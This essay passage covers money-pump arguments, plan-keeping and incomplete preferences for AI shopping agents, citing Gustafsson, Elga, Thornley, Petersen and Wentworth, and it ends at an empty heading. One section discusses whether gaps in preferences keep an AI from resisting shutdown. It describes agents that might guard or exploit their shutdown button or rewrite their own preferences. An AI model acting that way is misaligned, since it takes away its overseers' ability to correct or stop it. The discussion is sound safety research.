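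Gustafsson's point about costs applies to machines. If setting up a lock takes the user ten minutes and the exploiter is asking for one cent, the user does better to pay. But a designer can usually install the lock before any exploiter appears and spread the effort over thousands of dealings. Gustafsson can leave locks out of his example, but a real exploiter has to deal with any locks the designer has installed.

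The constraint approach is perhaps the least believable of the six for a person, but it is the easiest to build. Rabinowicz considers the objection that resolute choice merely adds a new option at the start, and replies that a resolute agent isn't a robot, because it faces a new decision at every step and could deviate each time. But a shopping agent may well be a robot in this sense if a few lines of code between the model and the wallet block any trade that breaks the plan.

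### Doing better by one's own lights

McClennen defends resolute choice by pointing to its results. If a sophisticated agent and a resolute one with the same cyclic preferences both face the upfront pump, the sophisticated agent ends up with A⁻ and the resolute one with A. Both prefer A to A⁻ at every stage, so even at the third offer the resolute agent can see that it is better off than it would have been without the ability to keep plans. According to Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen also uses this reasoning to explain why a later self should honour an earlier self's resolve. The later self has an incentive to do so when resolute choice gives the best outcome for the two of them together.

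However, by the third offer the agent already has the benefit, and by its own preferences it would do better still by taking C. McClennen's argument gives an agent a good reason to become the kind of agent that keeps its plans, but it less clearly gives the agent a reason to keep this plan at this point.

On the other hand, money-pump arguments use a loss as evidence against an agent's preferences, so it is a little awkward for them to give plan-keeping no credit for avoiding the loss. Gustafsson would say that the loss only exposes a fault in the preferences. In his view, the agent can't secure A at the first offer because its preferences are cyclic. McClennen could answer that the agent can't secure A because it is bad at keeping plans. Changing either the preferences or the plan-keeping would remove the loss, so the pump alone doesn't show which is at fault.

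Rabinowicz takes a position between them. He thinks resoluteness is well worth having but that rationality doesn't require it. People can control their later choices to varying degrees, better over short periods than long ones, and they can improve with training. What is rational for an agent at a given moment depends on its beliefs and values then, including its beliefs about how much control it has. He compares an agent's successive selves to the couple with shared assets and separate powers of decision, who would do well to coordinate but aren't irrational if they fail to. He therefore recommends what he calls wise choice, which means picking the best of the plans you expect you would carry out if you adopted them. A wise agent will refuse to pay in the upfront pump if it knows it keeps its plans, but it will pay if it knows it loses them overnight and the offers are a day apart. Developers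 would therefore need to measure how reliably a software agent keeps its plans before relying on it to do so.

In 2001, the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally defined invulnerability to money pumps in terms of an agent's behaviour. Roughly, an agent is invulnerable if no series of trades can leave it with a sure loss. An agent could achieve that by never trading, so they added a second requirement, maximal opportunism, which means roughly that the agent must also not pass up sure gains. They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency conditions. Those conditions include choosing as if from a single complete and transitive ranking, and the sure-thing principle: if you would choose X over Y whether or not some event happens, you should choose X before you find out.

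A simple example (not theirs) shows how this is possible. Suppose an agent with cyclic preferences makes any swap it likes, unless the swap would return it to something it has already owned, but with less money than before. It trades A for C and C for B, then refuses to trade B for A⁻, which is A minus some money. It would have accepted A plus a dollar. It also refuses the first offer of the upfront pump, which is A⁻ when it already has A. Yet an agent with the same preferences that started with B would accept A⁻. No single ranking fits both choices, because they depend on what each agent used to own.

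Cubitt and Sugden could recover the standard conditions only by adding two assumptions to maximal opportunism. The requirement to avoid sure losses and take sure gains is therefore not enough to show that an agent should have a consistent ranking. Gustafsson's argument also needs more than this requirement, and it relies heavily on separability.

### Sally and the two bets

Outside the money-pump literature, the best-known attack on plans concerns bets. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone offered two bets on rain, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so refusing both looks foolish.

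Elga argues against the view that a rational agent's probability for rain can be a range, say from 10% to 80%. The first bet is worth taking if the probability is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%. Since the range includes values above 60% and values below 40%, the agent is apparently allowed to refuse either bet, and so to refuse both. A defender of planning will say that an agent that refuses the first bet should plan at that point to accept the second, and then follow through.

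Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. He compares a situation in which she has refused the first bet with one in which nobody offered it to her. When the second bet comes, her possible gains and losses and her beliefs about the rain are the same in both situations, so she can't be rationally required to accept in one and free to refuse in the other. If breaking a plan upset her, she would have a reason not to do it, but Elga stipulates that it doesn't. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors. He says the same about the suggestion that each refusal is fine but the sequence of two refusals is irrational, and concludes that Sally's probability should have been a single number.

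In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler objects that Elga gives no argument for his starting assumption, that a rational agent will take at least one of the bets. Elga only asks readers to imagine someone refusing both and to agree that something has gone wrong. Chandler also objects that Elga values the first bet on its own, although Sally knows that the second is coming. What she gains by accepting the first depends on what she then does about the second.

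Elga (2012) conceded a point of this kind in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Suppose Sally judges each option by the lowest average payoff that any probability in her range gives it. If she takes the first bet, she will want the second as well, because holding both guarantees her $5. If she refuses the first, she will refuse the second too and get nothing. She can foresee this, so she takes both. She needs to know which bets she holds, but she doesn't need to remember any refusal or plan, and her choices satisfy separability. However, the same rule sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid useful information. It is also one of the theories Elga and Gustafsson had in mind when they devised their pump for agents who care about how good their evidence is.

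Brian Hedden's view, time-slice rationality, also offers a general defence of the principle behind the Sally case. On this view, what an agent should believe or do at a given time depends only on its state of mind at that time, and its beliefs about its own past attitudes count in the same way as its beliefs about other people's. This is surprising as a claim about people, but it fits an AI agent starting a new session rather well. If the agent finds a note that says "keep A" and doesn't remember writing it, it should treat the note like one from a colleague, as evidence that someone had a reason to keep A. If it then learns that the only reason was to beat the upfront pump, and that the pump has reached its last offer, the note gives it no reason to refuse C.

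In some cases the past clearly seems to matter. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just hand it over. The coin favours Abigail. If only the remaining options counted, the mother should want to toss again, because her options are the same as before. Gustafsson answers that separability survives, because Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. One can then ask why keeping A faithfully and keeping A by accident aren't different outcomes too. Gustafsson replies that we should distinguish outcomes only where it is rational to prefer one to the other, and he admits that this departs from a purely formal theory of choice. So both sides let some of the past count, but they disagree about which parts an agent may reasonably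 care about, and nobody has found a way to settle that by looking at trades.

### When a plan may change

A designer can make an agent keep its plans even while philosophers disagree about resolute choice. Deciding when the agent may abandon a plan is harder. For example, an agent that has committed to a morning flight should drop that plan if the user's meeting moves to the afternoon. An agent that can't do this will probably cost its user more in an ordinary month than a money pump would.

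One reasonable test is to reopen a plan only when the agent learns something that would have changed the plan if it had known at the start. The new meeting time passes this test, but the third offer in the upfront pump doesn't, because the agent already knew about C when it decided to keep A. The agent also has to be careful about the source of its news, since a seller can always announce that the price goes up tonight.

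The test can fail when offers are unexpected. Suppose the agent plans to keep A, and a seller makes a surprise offer of C. The agent might well have planned for C if it had known about the offer, so it revises its plan and swaps. It does the same when offered B, and again when offered A⁻. Each revision seems justified by a new offer, but together the swaps complete the standard money pump.

To prevent this, the agent has to ask what it would have planned if it had known about every option offered so far, including those it has since given up. At the last step the full list is A, C, B and A⁻. The uncovered-choice rule excludes A⁻ because A was once available, so the agent refuses A⁻ and keeps B. A stored plan is no longer enough, because the agent must also remember which options it has had.

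## Remembering rejected options when preferences are incomplete

An agent whose only weakness is its preferential gaps may not need a plan. It can keep a list of the options it has turned down and never choose anything strictly worse, by its own preferences, than an option on the list. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed this rule in 2023 while arguing about how advanced AI systems will behave. Many writers on AI safety had claimed that such systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility, because they would otherwise be open to exploitation. An agent with incomplete preferences doesn't act that way, but if it can still avoid money pumps, the threat of exploitation gives little reason to expect that advanced systems will have complete preferences.

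In the two-trade pump, the agent swaps its apple (A) for the orange (B), then refuses the soured apple (A⁻) because it is worse than the apple, which is on the agent's list of rejected options. The agent didn't prefer the soured apple to the orange, so refusing doesn't leave it with something it likes less. Repeating the offer doesn't help the exploiter, because the agent refuses the tenth offer for the same reason as the first.

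The agent can't rank the orange and the soured apple, so it has to settle the choice some other way. Consulting a list of rejected options is no less reasonable than tossing a coin, even if someone who accepts separability will say that the apple is gone and should no longer matter.

### Why the rule doesn't override strict preferences

Thornley also argued that the rule never makes an agent act against a strict preference. His proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences (if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z), knows in advance which trades it will face, and can do backward induction.

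Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because X ≻ Y. By transitivity, X ≻ Z, so both remaining outcomes are strictly worse than X. An agent that knew the offers and could predict its own choices would never have turned down X to face this choice, so the rule can't push it towards Z against its own preference.

Because preferences are transitive, anything worse than a forbidden option is also worse than the rejected option that ruled it out, so the rule forbids it too. A permitted option is therefore never strictly worse than a forbidden one. The assumptions about knowledge and foresight ensure that the rule always permits something.

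### Offers that come as a surprise

A shopping agent usually doesn't know which offers are coming. But if it can always keep what it holds, it doesn't need to. Suppose its strict preferences are transitive and stay the same. It accepts any permitted offer that it strictly prefers to its holding, and it never accepts one that is strictly worse than its holding. Then its holding is never strictly worse than anything on its list. This is true at the start, when the list is empty, and it remains true whatever happens to the next offer:

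1. The agent refuses because it doesn't prefer the offer to its holding. The offer goes on the list, but it isn't better than the holding.
2. The agent refuses because the rule forbids the offer, which means that something on the list is better than the offer. If the offer were better than the holding, that item would be better than the holding too, and nothing on the list is. So again the offer isn't better than the holding.
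3. The agent accepts. Nothing on the list is better than the new holding, or the rule would have forbidden it. The old holding now goes on the list, and it isn't better than the new one, because the agent never trades down.

The rule therefore always allows the agent to keep what it has, and never makes it refuse an offer that it strictly prefers to its current holding. However long the trading lasts, the agent can't end up with something strictly worse than an option it once held or could have had. If a seller presents several options at once, the agent should take one that it prefers to its holding, provided it doesn't prefer any of the others to that one. If there is no such option, it should keep what it has.

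The traveller can't rank the morning and evening flights. Once the agent has accepted the free change to the evening flight, the morning flight is on its list of rejected options, so the rule forbids paying $15 to change back. If the airline then offers the morning flight with a $30 voucher, the agent may accept or refuse, because the offer is better than the original morning flight but the agent can't rank it against the evening one. If it refuses, the rule forbids it from later accepting the morning flight with a $20 voucher, because it has already turned down the same flight with $30. The agent loses nothing by its own preferences, but its arbitrary refusal has ruled out an offer that the traveller might have been glad to take.

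The guarantee covers only options that the agent has seen. If the agent refuses the evening flight at the start, it may never learn that the airline would have swapped that flight for the morning flight plus a voucher.

### Where the argument breaks

Sometimes an agent can't keep what it holds. Suppose the airline cancels the evening flight and offers the morning flight for $15 or for $40. Both offers are strictly worse than the free morning flight on the list, so the rule forbids both, but the traveller still has to fly. A sensible designer would let the agent take the cheaper one and tell the user. But the user then pays $15 for a flight they once had for free, and a seller that can cancel what it hands over can cause this deliberately. So before accepting a free swap, the agent should check whether it can count on keeping what it gets.

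The argument also fails if strict preferences aren't transitive. A reader put such a case to Thornley. An agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered a choice between A and C, it may take C. It then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, and ends up with A minus two cents. The rejected-option rule blocks the swap to B, because the agent has already rejected A, which is better than B minus a penny. But the agent prefers B minus a penny to the C it holds, so the rule overrides a strict preference.

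Thornley replied that an agent that knows the offers in advance will see that C leads to A minus two cents, and so will take A straight away. But he had become less convinced that it is reasonable to assume such knowledge when predicting what advanced AI agents will do, and he said the pump seems to work without it. Transitivity therefore matters a great deal for an agent that doesn't know which offers are coming.

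### Running the rule on a strict cycle

An agent with cyclic preferences can follow the rule too. In the standard pump, it swaps A for C and adds A to its list of rejected options. The exploiter then offers B, which the agent prefers to C, but the rule forbids the swap because A ≻ B. The agent stops at C, having paid nothing. It ends up where the sophisticated agent did, without having to look ahead.

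By refusing B, though, the agent has put B on its list, and it prefers B to C. If an exploiter offers B again, the rule forbids both taking B (because of A) and keeping C (because of B). The designer could solve this by telling the agent to keep what it has whenever the rule permits nothing, and the agent would then end up with C. Alternatively, the designer could leave off the list any option that the agent refused only because the rule forbade it. With transitive preferences, omitting these options makes no difference, because anything worse than them is also worse than the option that ruled them out.

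In the upfront pump, the agent holds A and is offered A⁻, then B, then C. Suppose the agent foresees that it will follow the rule. At the last offer, B will be on its list, and B ≻ C, so it will refuse C. At the second, A⁻ will be on its list, and A⁻ ≻ B, so it will refuse B. Refusing the first offer therefore leaves it with A, so it refuses and pays nothing. A myopic agent also keeps A, because the rule forbids the final swap to C. An agent that looks ahead but leaves the rule out of its forecast does pay. It expects to take B at the second offer, and the rule doesn't stop it from paying at the first, because its list is still empty.

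In both pumps, the rule works by overriding a preference. The agent refuses B while holding C, and refuses C while holding A, although it would prefer to swap each time. This is the counter-preferential approach again, except that the agent follows a list of rejected options instead of a plan. Gustafsson's objection to that approach in *Money-Pump Arguments* also applies here.

A designer may be able to avoid the conflict by replacing the agent's cyclic preferences with incomplete ones. The shopping agent's preferences were cyclic because it preferred whichever laptop won on two criteria out of three. If it preferred one laptop to another only when the first was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, it would be unable to rank the three laptops. Its strict preferences would then be transitive, and the rule would protect it without overriding any of them.

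### Petersen's more general rule

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a related rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, that always leaves the agent a choice. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, the agent first strikes out every option that is strictly worse than another. It then strikes out any option it considers exactly as good as one already struck out, and repeats this step until there are no more to strike out. The remaining options are acceptable.

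Bradley shows that some option is always left if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of options, each ranked at least as high as the next, contains a strict preference. This condition is weaker than transitivity, and the agent in the reader's case, which has a gap between A and C, satisfies it. An agent with the strict cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A violates it and would strike out all three options, because each is worse than another. Petersen's results therefore don't apply to agents with cyclic preferences.

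Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is acceptable if it passes Strong Maximality among the plans still available and no other plan that passes was more choiceworthy earlier. After the first swap in the two-trade pump, the agent can keep the orange or take the soured apple, and both pass. But at the start, when the unsoured apple was also available, the orange passed and the soured apple didn't, so the agent keeps the orange. When the airline cancels the evening flight, only the $15 morning flight passes, so the agent takes it. The agent uses the past only to choose among options that pass, so the rule can't make it choose against its preferences.

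Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, which combines two requirements that Cubitt and Sugden kept separate. The proofs cover each way of choosing in turn. For a sophisticated agent, backward induction can't select an option where the agent's preferences have a gap. Petersen therefore has the agent solve the problem once for each option it might choose there and then compare the solutions, a method that goes back to Rabinowicz.

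| How the agent chooses | Rule it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Strong Maximality | Its preferences never force it into a loss, but it can still drift into one |
| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | It ends only with outcomes that were acceptable at the start |
| Sophisticated | Strong Maximality | It can end with less than it could have had |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | It ends only with outcomes that were acceptable at the start |
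| Resolute | Either | It is safe because it keeps to its original plan |

The naive agent can be safe here, even though it lost money in the standard pump, where its preferences were cyclic. This protection also covers trades that depend on chance, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A sophisticated agent doesn't need that condition, so Petersen's result would apply even if a seller predicted the agent's later choices and acted on the prediction.

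To apply the rule, the agent has to remember which plans were open to it earlier and how it ranked them, including options it knew it could reach but never formally refused. If it loses this record, it can apply only Strong Maximality and may take the soured apple.

For surprise offers, Petersen extends the rule so that the agent never picks an option if it knew it could have had a better one earlier. Improvements that appear later on a path the agent has already passed up don't count, because it couldn't have known about them. An agent with complete preferences would also miss these improvements.

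### The dispute about closing the gaps

Each refusal rules out more options. After enough trades, an agent that began with many gaps in its preferences might choose as if it could rank everything. This matters to Thornley because he hopes to use gaps to make AI systems safe to switch off. An agent with a gap between being shut down sooner and being shut down later would have no reason to spend resources pressing its shutdown button or guarding it. In a shopping agent, a gap often means that the user hasn't made up their mind, so an agent that closes the gap decides for the user.

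In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that agents have an incentive to close gaps in their own preferences. They model an agent with gaps as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and must both agree to any swap of toppings. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. So John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Both can do better by signing a contract to give up these vetoes.

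Suppose, to simplify, that a coin toss decides whether John and David hold mushroom and get one offer of anchovy, or hold anchovy and get one offer of pepperoni. With the vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. Without the vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. On Wentworth and Lorell's scale, which gives each topping from zero to four points, removing the vetoes gains both John and David half a point on average.

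If the pepperoni offer is three times as likely as the anchovy offer, David would lose by giving up his veto altogether. Randomising the contract solves this. If he gives up his veto with probability one third, anchovy is as common as before, and both of them gain.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that such a contract is available whenever an agent has a gap that a small improvement doesn't close. Only agents whose preferences can be described by a utility function have nothing to gain, so Wentworth and Lorell expect agents with gaps to commit themselves to more complete preferences or to rewrite themselves. They acknowledge weak points in the argument. For example, John and David might disagree about which offers are likely, or might want a topping only because they can trade it for a better one later. The model is also inconsistent, because John and David think about the future when they sign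 the contract but not when they trade.

In his reply, Thornley proposes that an agent should compare whole sequences of trades. John and David, by contrast, make a swap only if it is an immediate improvement for both. Under Thornley's Caprice Rule, an agent avoids any sequence if another available sequence is at least as good on each of the agent's rankings and better on at least one, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If this agent holds mushroom and can see that anchovy leads to pepperoni, it won't stay with mushroom, so it gets the gain without a contract. An agent that can't foresee the pepperoni won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a designer who does look ahead might still want to complete the preferences of an agent that doesn't.

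Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead perfectly well and still not know which offers it will get. Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. If there is an even chance that a pepperoni offer will follow, accepting anchovy gives the agent some chance of ending up with pepperoni and otherwise leaves it with anchovy.

This seems to work, but it gives Wentworth part of what he wanted. An agent that plans before the coin toss will see that refusing both offers is worse than accepting both, by John's ranking and by David's. It may still plan to accept only one. But if it plans to accept both, it will swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, as it would have under the contract.

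Petersen calls it "trammelling" when repeated choices shrink the set of options that an agent finds acceptable, and argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what lies ahead. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might stand between a bale of hay and a bucket of water, five metres from each, and be unable to compare them. Once it starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it could just as well have set off towards the water.

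Petersen finds that trammelling can occur when offers come as a surprise, but only if the offers bring new options. For example, after the traveller's agent has turned down the morning flight with a $30 voucher, it must refuse the same flight with a $20 voucher, even though it can't rank that option against the evening flight.

Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Petersen proves that the best option in each class then always stays acceptable, however many trades the agent makes. If the $30 voucher is the best morning offer, the agent may still choose either the voucher or the best evening flight.

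The limit has limited use in shopping because it applies only when no discount, however large, can settle a choice between classes. Most travellers who can't decide between the two flights would take the morning one for a $500 voucher. The agent can then rank some morning flights against some evening ones, so the two no longer form separate classes. A weaker result still applies if preferences are transitive. The agent may choose freely among options it can't rank, as long as it has never known of anything strictly better than any of them.

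In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that this defines the problem away. The agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at once. An agent that has picked a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button might then stop people from pressing it. Wentworth argued that safety depends on what the agent does, so it helps little that other plans were acceptable beforehand.

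Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and said that other parts of Thornley's proposal must ensure that safety. But those parts work only if the agent doesn't mind which of several outcomes it gets, and the set of acceptable plans shows that it doesn't mind. Petersen also denied that one choice reveals a complete ranking. An agent that picks B from A, A⁺ and B today may pick A⁺ from the same three tomorrow.

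Another participant thought the trouble started earlier. Suppose an agent can keep A, or take B and then have the chance to swap B for A⁺. Petersen's rule allows it to end with A⁺ or B, but not with A, so it will reliably give up A for B even though it can't rank the two. If the button stays unpressed in A and A⁺ but someone presses it in B, the agent will let the button be pressed because that gives it a chance to get A⁺, which it prefers to A. The gap in its preferences between A and B was supposed to prevent it from having such reasons.

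By the end of the exchange, Wentworth had restated the question as whether a capable agent that follows Petersen's rule would still show gaps in its behaviour, for example by refusing to pay for a move in either direction. Petersen saw reasons for optimism but had not yet worked out how to combine the rule with the rest of Thornley's proposal. Wentworth seems right to focus on behaviour when it comes to shutdown, because a proof about which plans were acceptable at the start doesn't settle how the agent will behave.

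For a shopping agent, the answer depends partly on which choices count as one series. If the list of rejected options carries over between trips, last month's refusal of a $30 voucher still restricts the agent this month. If each trip starts a new list, the agent can choose freely again, but a patient exploiter can use the next trip to start over.

### Staying put and following precedents

An older proposal, which economists call status quo maintenance, is for agents with gaps in their preferences to keep what they have unless they are offered something clearly better. Mandler's (2005) *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* connected such gaps with choices that look irrational but do no harm. An agent following this rule keeps A when offered B, keeps B when offered A⁺, and swaps A for A⁺. An observer who ignores what it held each time would conclude that it chooses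 A over B, B over A⁺ and A⁺ over A, which is a cycle. But no exploiter can make money from this, because the agent only swaps what it has for something clearly better.

Mandler's later chapter *The Rationality of Choice* (2025) argues that agents can protect themselves from harm simply by staying put in this way. Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* (2013) recommends the same policy for options whose values have no common measure. John and David also follow this policy, and they show its drawback, which is that an agent that never makes a sideways move can't get from A through B to A⁺.

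*Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, treats staying put as one of two good ways to act when preferences don't settle a choice. The other is to choose arbitrarily once and then stay consistent with that choice.

Many people do seem to keep what they have. The article's supplement reports a study in which 470 students put a price on a university mug. On average, buyers were willing to pay up to $7.02, while sellers wanted at least $11.23. Ownership doesn't fully explain this difference, because a smaller one appeared among students who owned nothing and chose between the mug and money. They would take the mug over amounts below $7.36 and the money if it was above $9.50. If users are often this unsure what something is worth, their agents will have to deal with many gaps in their preferences.

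The supplement to *Choices Without Preferences* also describes simulations of three policies for choosing between goods when the trader prefers neither. Each simulated trader held two goods and preferred one good to another only if it was better on both of two measures. In each of 50 rounds, the trader could swap one of its goods for a random new one. When it preferred neither good, a trader following the first policy chose at random, and one following the second kept what it had. The third policy was to follow precedent, so a trader that had once picked B over A treated B as better from then on and accepted any other rankings this implied. The simulation gave pairs of traders with different policies the same offers, a million times for each pairing, and counted how often one trader ended up with clearly better goods than the other.

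With perfect memory, the trader that followed precedents never did clearly worse than either of the others. It beat the one that stayed put, but only 0.34% of the time. When each precedent had a 1% chance of being lost in every round, the trader that stayed put sometimes beat the one that followed precedents. At 10%, its advantage was much larger. A precedent from the first round has about a 61% chance of lasting to the final round at the 1% rate, but less than a 1% chance at the 10% rate.

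These results apply only indirectly to the rejected-option rule, which the simulations didn't include. After a swap from A to B, the rule forbids only options worse than A, while a precedent would also forbid going back to A. Following precedents therefore deliberately fills gaps in the trader's preferences. The supplement suggests a compact version of this approach in which the trader stores two numbers, the lowest and highest weight it might give to one measure relative to the other, and narrows that range with every arbitrary choice. If the range shrinks to a single weight, the trader can rank all the options.

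How much forgetting harms a trader also depends on what the trader does before it has any precedents. In further simulations, forgetting harmed traders that chose at random more than traders that refused unranked offers unless a precedent required them to accept. If such a trader loses all its precedents, it goes back to refusing every unranked offer.

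## Fixed trading rules that need little or no memory

An agent that refuses every offer it can't rank doesn't rely on a record of past choices that could be lost. Before deployment, a designer can set other rules like this that depend only on the offer and what the agent has now. Because these rules ignore the past, the agent will also refuse some trades the user would have liked.

### One price list for every session

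Suppose every session uses the same complete price list. The agent makes a swap only if the new item, minus any fee, is worth more on the list than the old one:

value of new item − fee > value of old item

If a series of swaps brings the agent back to the item it started with, adding these inequalities cancels the item values and leaves the requirement that the total fees be less than zero. That is impossible unless someone pays the agent to trade, so the agent can't end up paying to return to its starting item, however many sessions the trades are spread over.

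No list can match a user whose preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, so the designer has to drop one of the three preferences. Which one matters in the standard pump, where the exploiter offers C for A, B for C and A⁻ for B:

- Without C ≻ A, the agent keeps A.
- Without B ≻ C, it takes C and stops there.
- Without A ≻ B, it takes C, then B, and refuses A⁻. It has paid nothing, but the user likes B less than A.

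The list also stops the gap pump with the apple and the orange. If both are listed at $1, the agent keeps the apple because swapping gains nothing. If the orange is listed at $1.05 instead, the agent takes the orange and refuses the soured apple. But it would then pay up to five cents to swap an apple for an orange, although the user has no preference between the two.

Some programs that trade cryptocurrency already work similarly. An automated market maker holds a pool of two assets and swaps one for the other with anyone who asks. A common design keeps the product of the two quantities constant. If the pool holds 100 of each and a trader puts in 25 of the first, the trader gets 20 of the second, because 125 × 80 = 100 × 100. Putting the 20 back returns the 25. If the pool keeps a 0.3% fee on whatever comes in, it gains about 0.12 of the first asset from the same round trip. According to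 *The Geometry of Constant Function Market Makers* (2023), a market maker can be described without its trade history if several trades in a row have the same effect as one combined trade.

Lee (2023), in *All AMMs are CFMMs. All DeFi markets have invariants*, proves that no series of trades can leave a trading system worse off if the system has a score that never falls when it trades and is always higher for better holdings. The converse holds for systems that accept gifts, given a technical condition that computer programs meet. So an agent that decides by its current holdings alone, and takes free improvements, is safe only if some such score fits its behaviour, even if nobody wrote the score down. The agent can still have preferential gaps. If it would never trade either of two holdings for the other, even through a series of trades, more than one score fits its behaviour.

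The price list needs no trade record, but it has to stay the same. Suppose an agent that starts with A values C at $5 more than A in Monday's session, then A at $5 more than C in Friday's. A seller can charge almost $5 for each swap, and the agent ends up with A again, nearly $10 poorer. This could easily happen if a language model estimates the values afresh each time. A safety margin helps if each item's estimate stays within $1 of a fixed value for that item. The estimated gain from a swap is then off by at most $2, so an agent that only accepts swaps with an estimated gain of more than $2 always gains by the fixed values. However, it also turns down honest swaps with smaller estimated gains.

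### Refusing unsolicited trades

An agent that refuses every trade it didn't seek out keeps A in the standard pump, the gap pump, and the upfront pump, where the exploiter charges the agent to be left alone. The agent needs no record, only a way to tell whether it started the dealing.

It can be hard to tell whether an offer is unsolicited. A seller can advertise a swap and wait for the agent to ask about it, or cancel a flight so that the agent has to look for another. An agent with cyclic preferences that searches for better deals may also trade in a circle without receiving any unsolicited offers.

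An agent that follows the rule also gives up every unsolicited gain, including free upgrades, so it isn't invulnerable in the sense of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which requires that an agent never pass up a sure gain.

To measure what the user loses when the agent refuses trades, a designer has to hold the user's preferences fixed. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, criticises economists who explain people's attachment to what they have by letting their preferences change with their possessions. Under that approach, nobody can judge whether a decision left someone better or worse off. A designer who reads every refusal as a sign that the agent preferred what it had would have the same problem, and would conclude that the user loses nothing under the rule.

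### Trading across a gap in one direction

A one-way rule might let the agent swap apples for oranges but never oranges for apples. In the gap pump, the agent then trades its apple for the orange and refuses the soured apple. If the rule allows only swaps of oranges for apples, the agent keeps its original apple. To follow either rule, the agent needs only a table of permitted directions.

The allowed directions of trade have to apply to kinds of goods. If the designer set them separately for each option, the agent might be allowed to trade the apple for the orange and the orange for the soured apple, which is the money pump. The directions also mustn't form a circle, because an agent that may trade apples for oranges, oranges for pears and pears for apples can pay a fee at every step.

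The rule doesn't stop the standard pump, because cyclic preferences needn't contain any gaps. The agent makes all three swaps and ends up with A⁻.

Even where the rule works, it can block good trades. A traveller's agent might be allowed to switch only from morning flights to evening ones. Once it has switched, it must refuse a morning flight that comes with a $30 voucher, although the rejected-option rule would have let it accept.

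Choosing the direction well requires some knowledge of the market. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley gives an example that one can retell with flights. The agent has to pick a morning or an evening flight, and can't rank them. Half the time, the airline later offers evening passengers the morning flight with a voucher. The other half, it offers morning passengers the evening flight with a voucher. An agent that doesn't foresee this and picks the morning flight with probability p has a chance of

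0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

of ending up with a flight strictly worse than one it could have had. The p cancels, so always picking the same flight doesn't help. If the offer to evening passengers came 60% of the time, always picking the evening flight would cut the chance to 40%. Thornley adds that the lowest chance of a miss isn't always best, because some misses cost much more than others.

### Capping the fees

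A cap limits the total the agent may pay in swap fees. With a $10 cap and a pump that costs $1 per lap, the agent completes ten laps and then refuses to pay any more. It may still make the free swaps, from A to C and from C to B, and then be stuck with B because it can't pay to get back to A. A better version also refuses free swaps once the agent reaches the cap.

The cap doesn't require any theory of the user's preferences, but it treats every fee alike. Once the agent has spent the $10, it also turns down a $15 rebooking that would save the user $100. The cap also doesn't limit losses that aren't fees, such as a worse seat or a later delivery.

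A spending cap requires the agent to remember only one number, the total paid so far, but that number has to carry over from one session to the next. If a reset clears it, the agent can spend the full budget again. An agent with a $10 cap that resets daily can lose $300 in 30 days.

The table shows what happens if the exploiter keeps going at $1 per lap. The agent starts with A, and the cap is the simple version.

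| Rule | Standard pump | Gap pump | What must persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | A, B or C, no fees | A or B, no fees | The list |
| Refuse unsolicited trades | A, no fees | A, no fees | Only the rule |
| One-way across gaps | Loses $1 every lap | A or B, no fees | The permitted directions |
| $10 fee cap | B, and $10 poorer | At worst B, and $10 poorer | The fee counter |

### Holdings and balances as memory

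All four rules also use the agent's holdings, which survive a reset because they exist outside the agent. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how an agent's surroundings can serve as its memory. In the paper, an artifact is an observation that guarantees the agent observed another particular thing earlier. For example, a reader who finds the corner of a page folded knows that they saw it unfolded before. The paper proves that one can drop at least one observation from any history that contains an artifact without losing information about what comes next.

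They also ran experiments in which simple learning programs searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal. A program that could see the shortest path earned more reward with 16 adjustable numbers per action than a program that couldn't see it earned with 64.

A shopping agent that started with A and now holds B can tell that it has traded. But once it has traded its way back to A, only its bank balance differs from the start. In an ordinary account, a lower balance is weak evidence of trading, because the money could have gone on groceries. A prepaid card used only for swap fees gives much better evidence. It also enforces a cap on those fees, because the bank tracks the balance and resetting the agent doesn't refill the card.

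### When refusing everything pays

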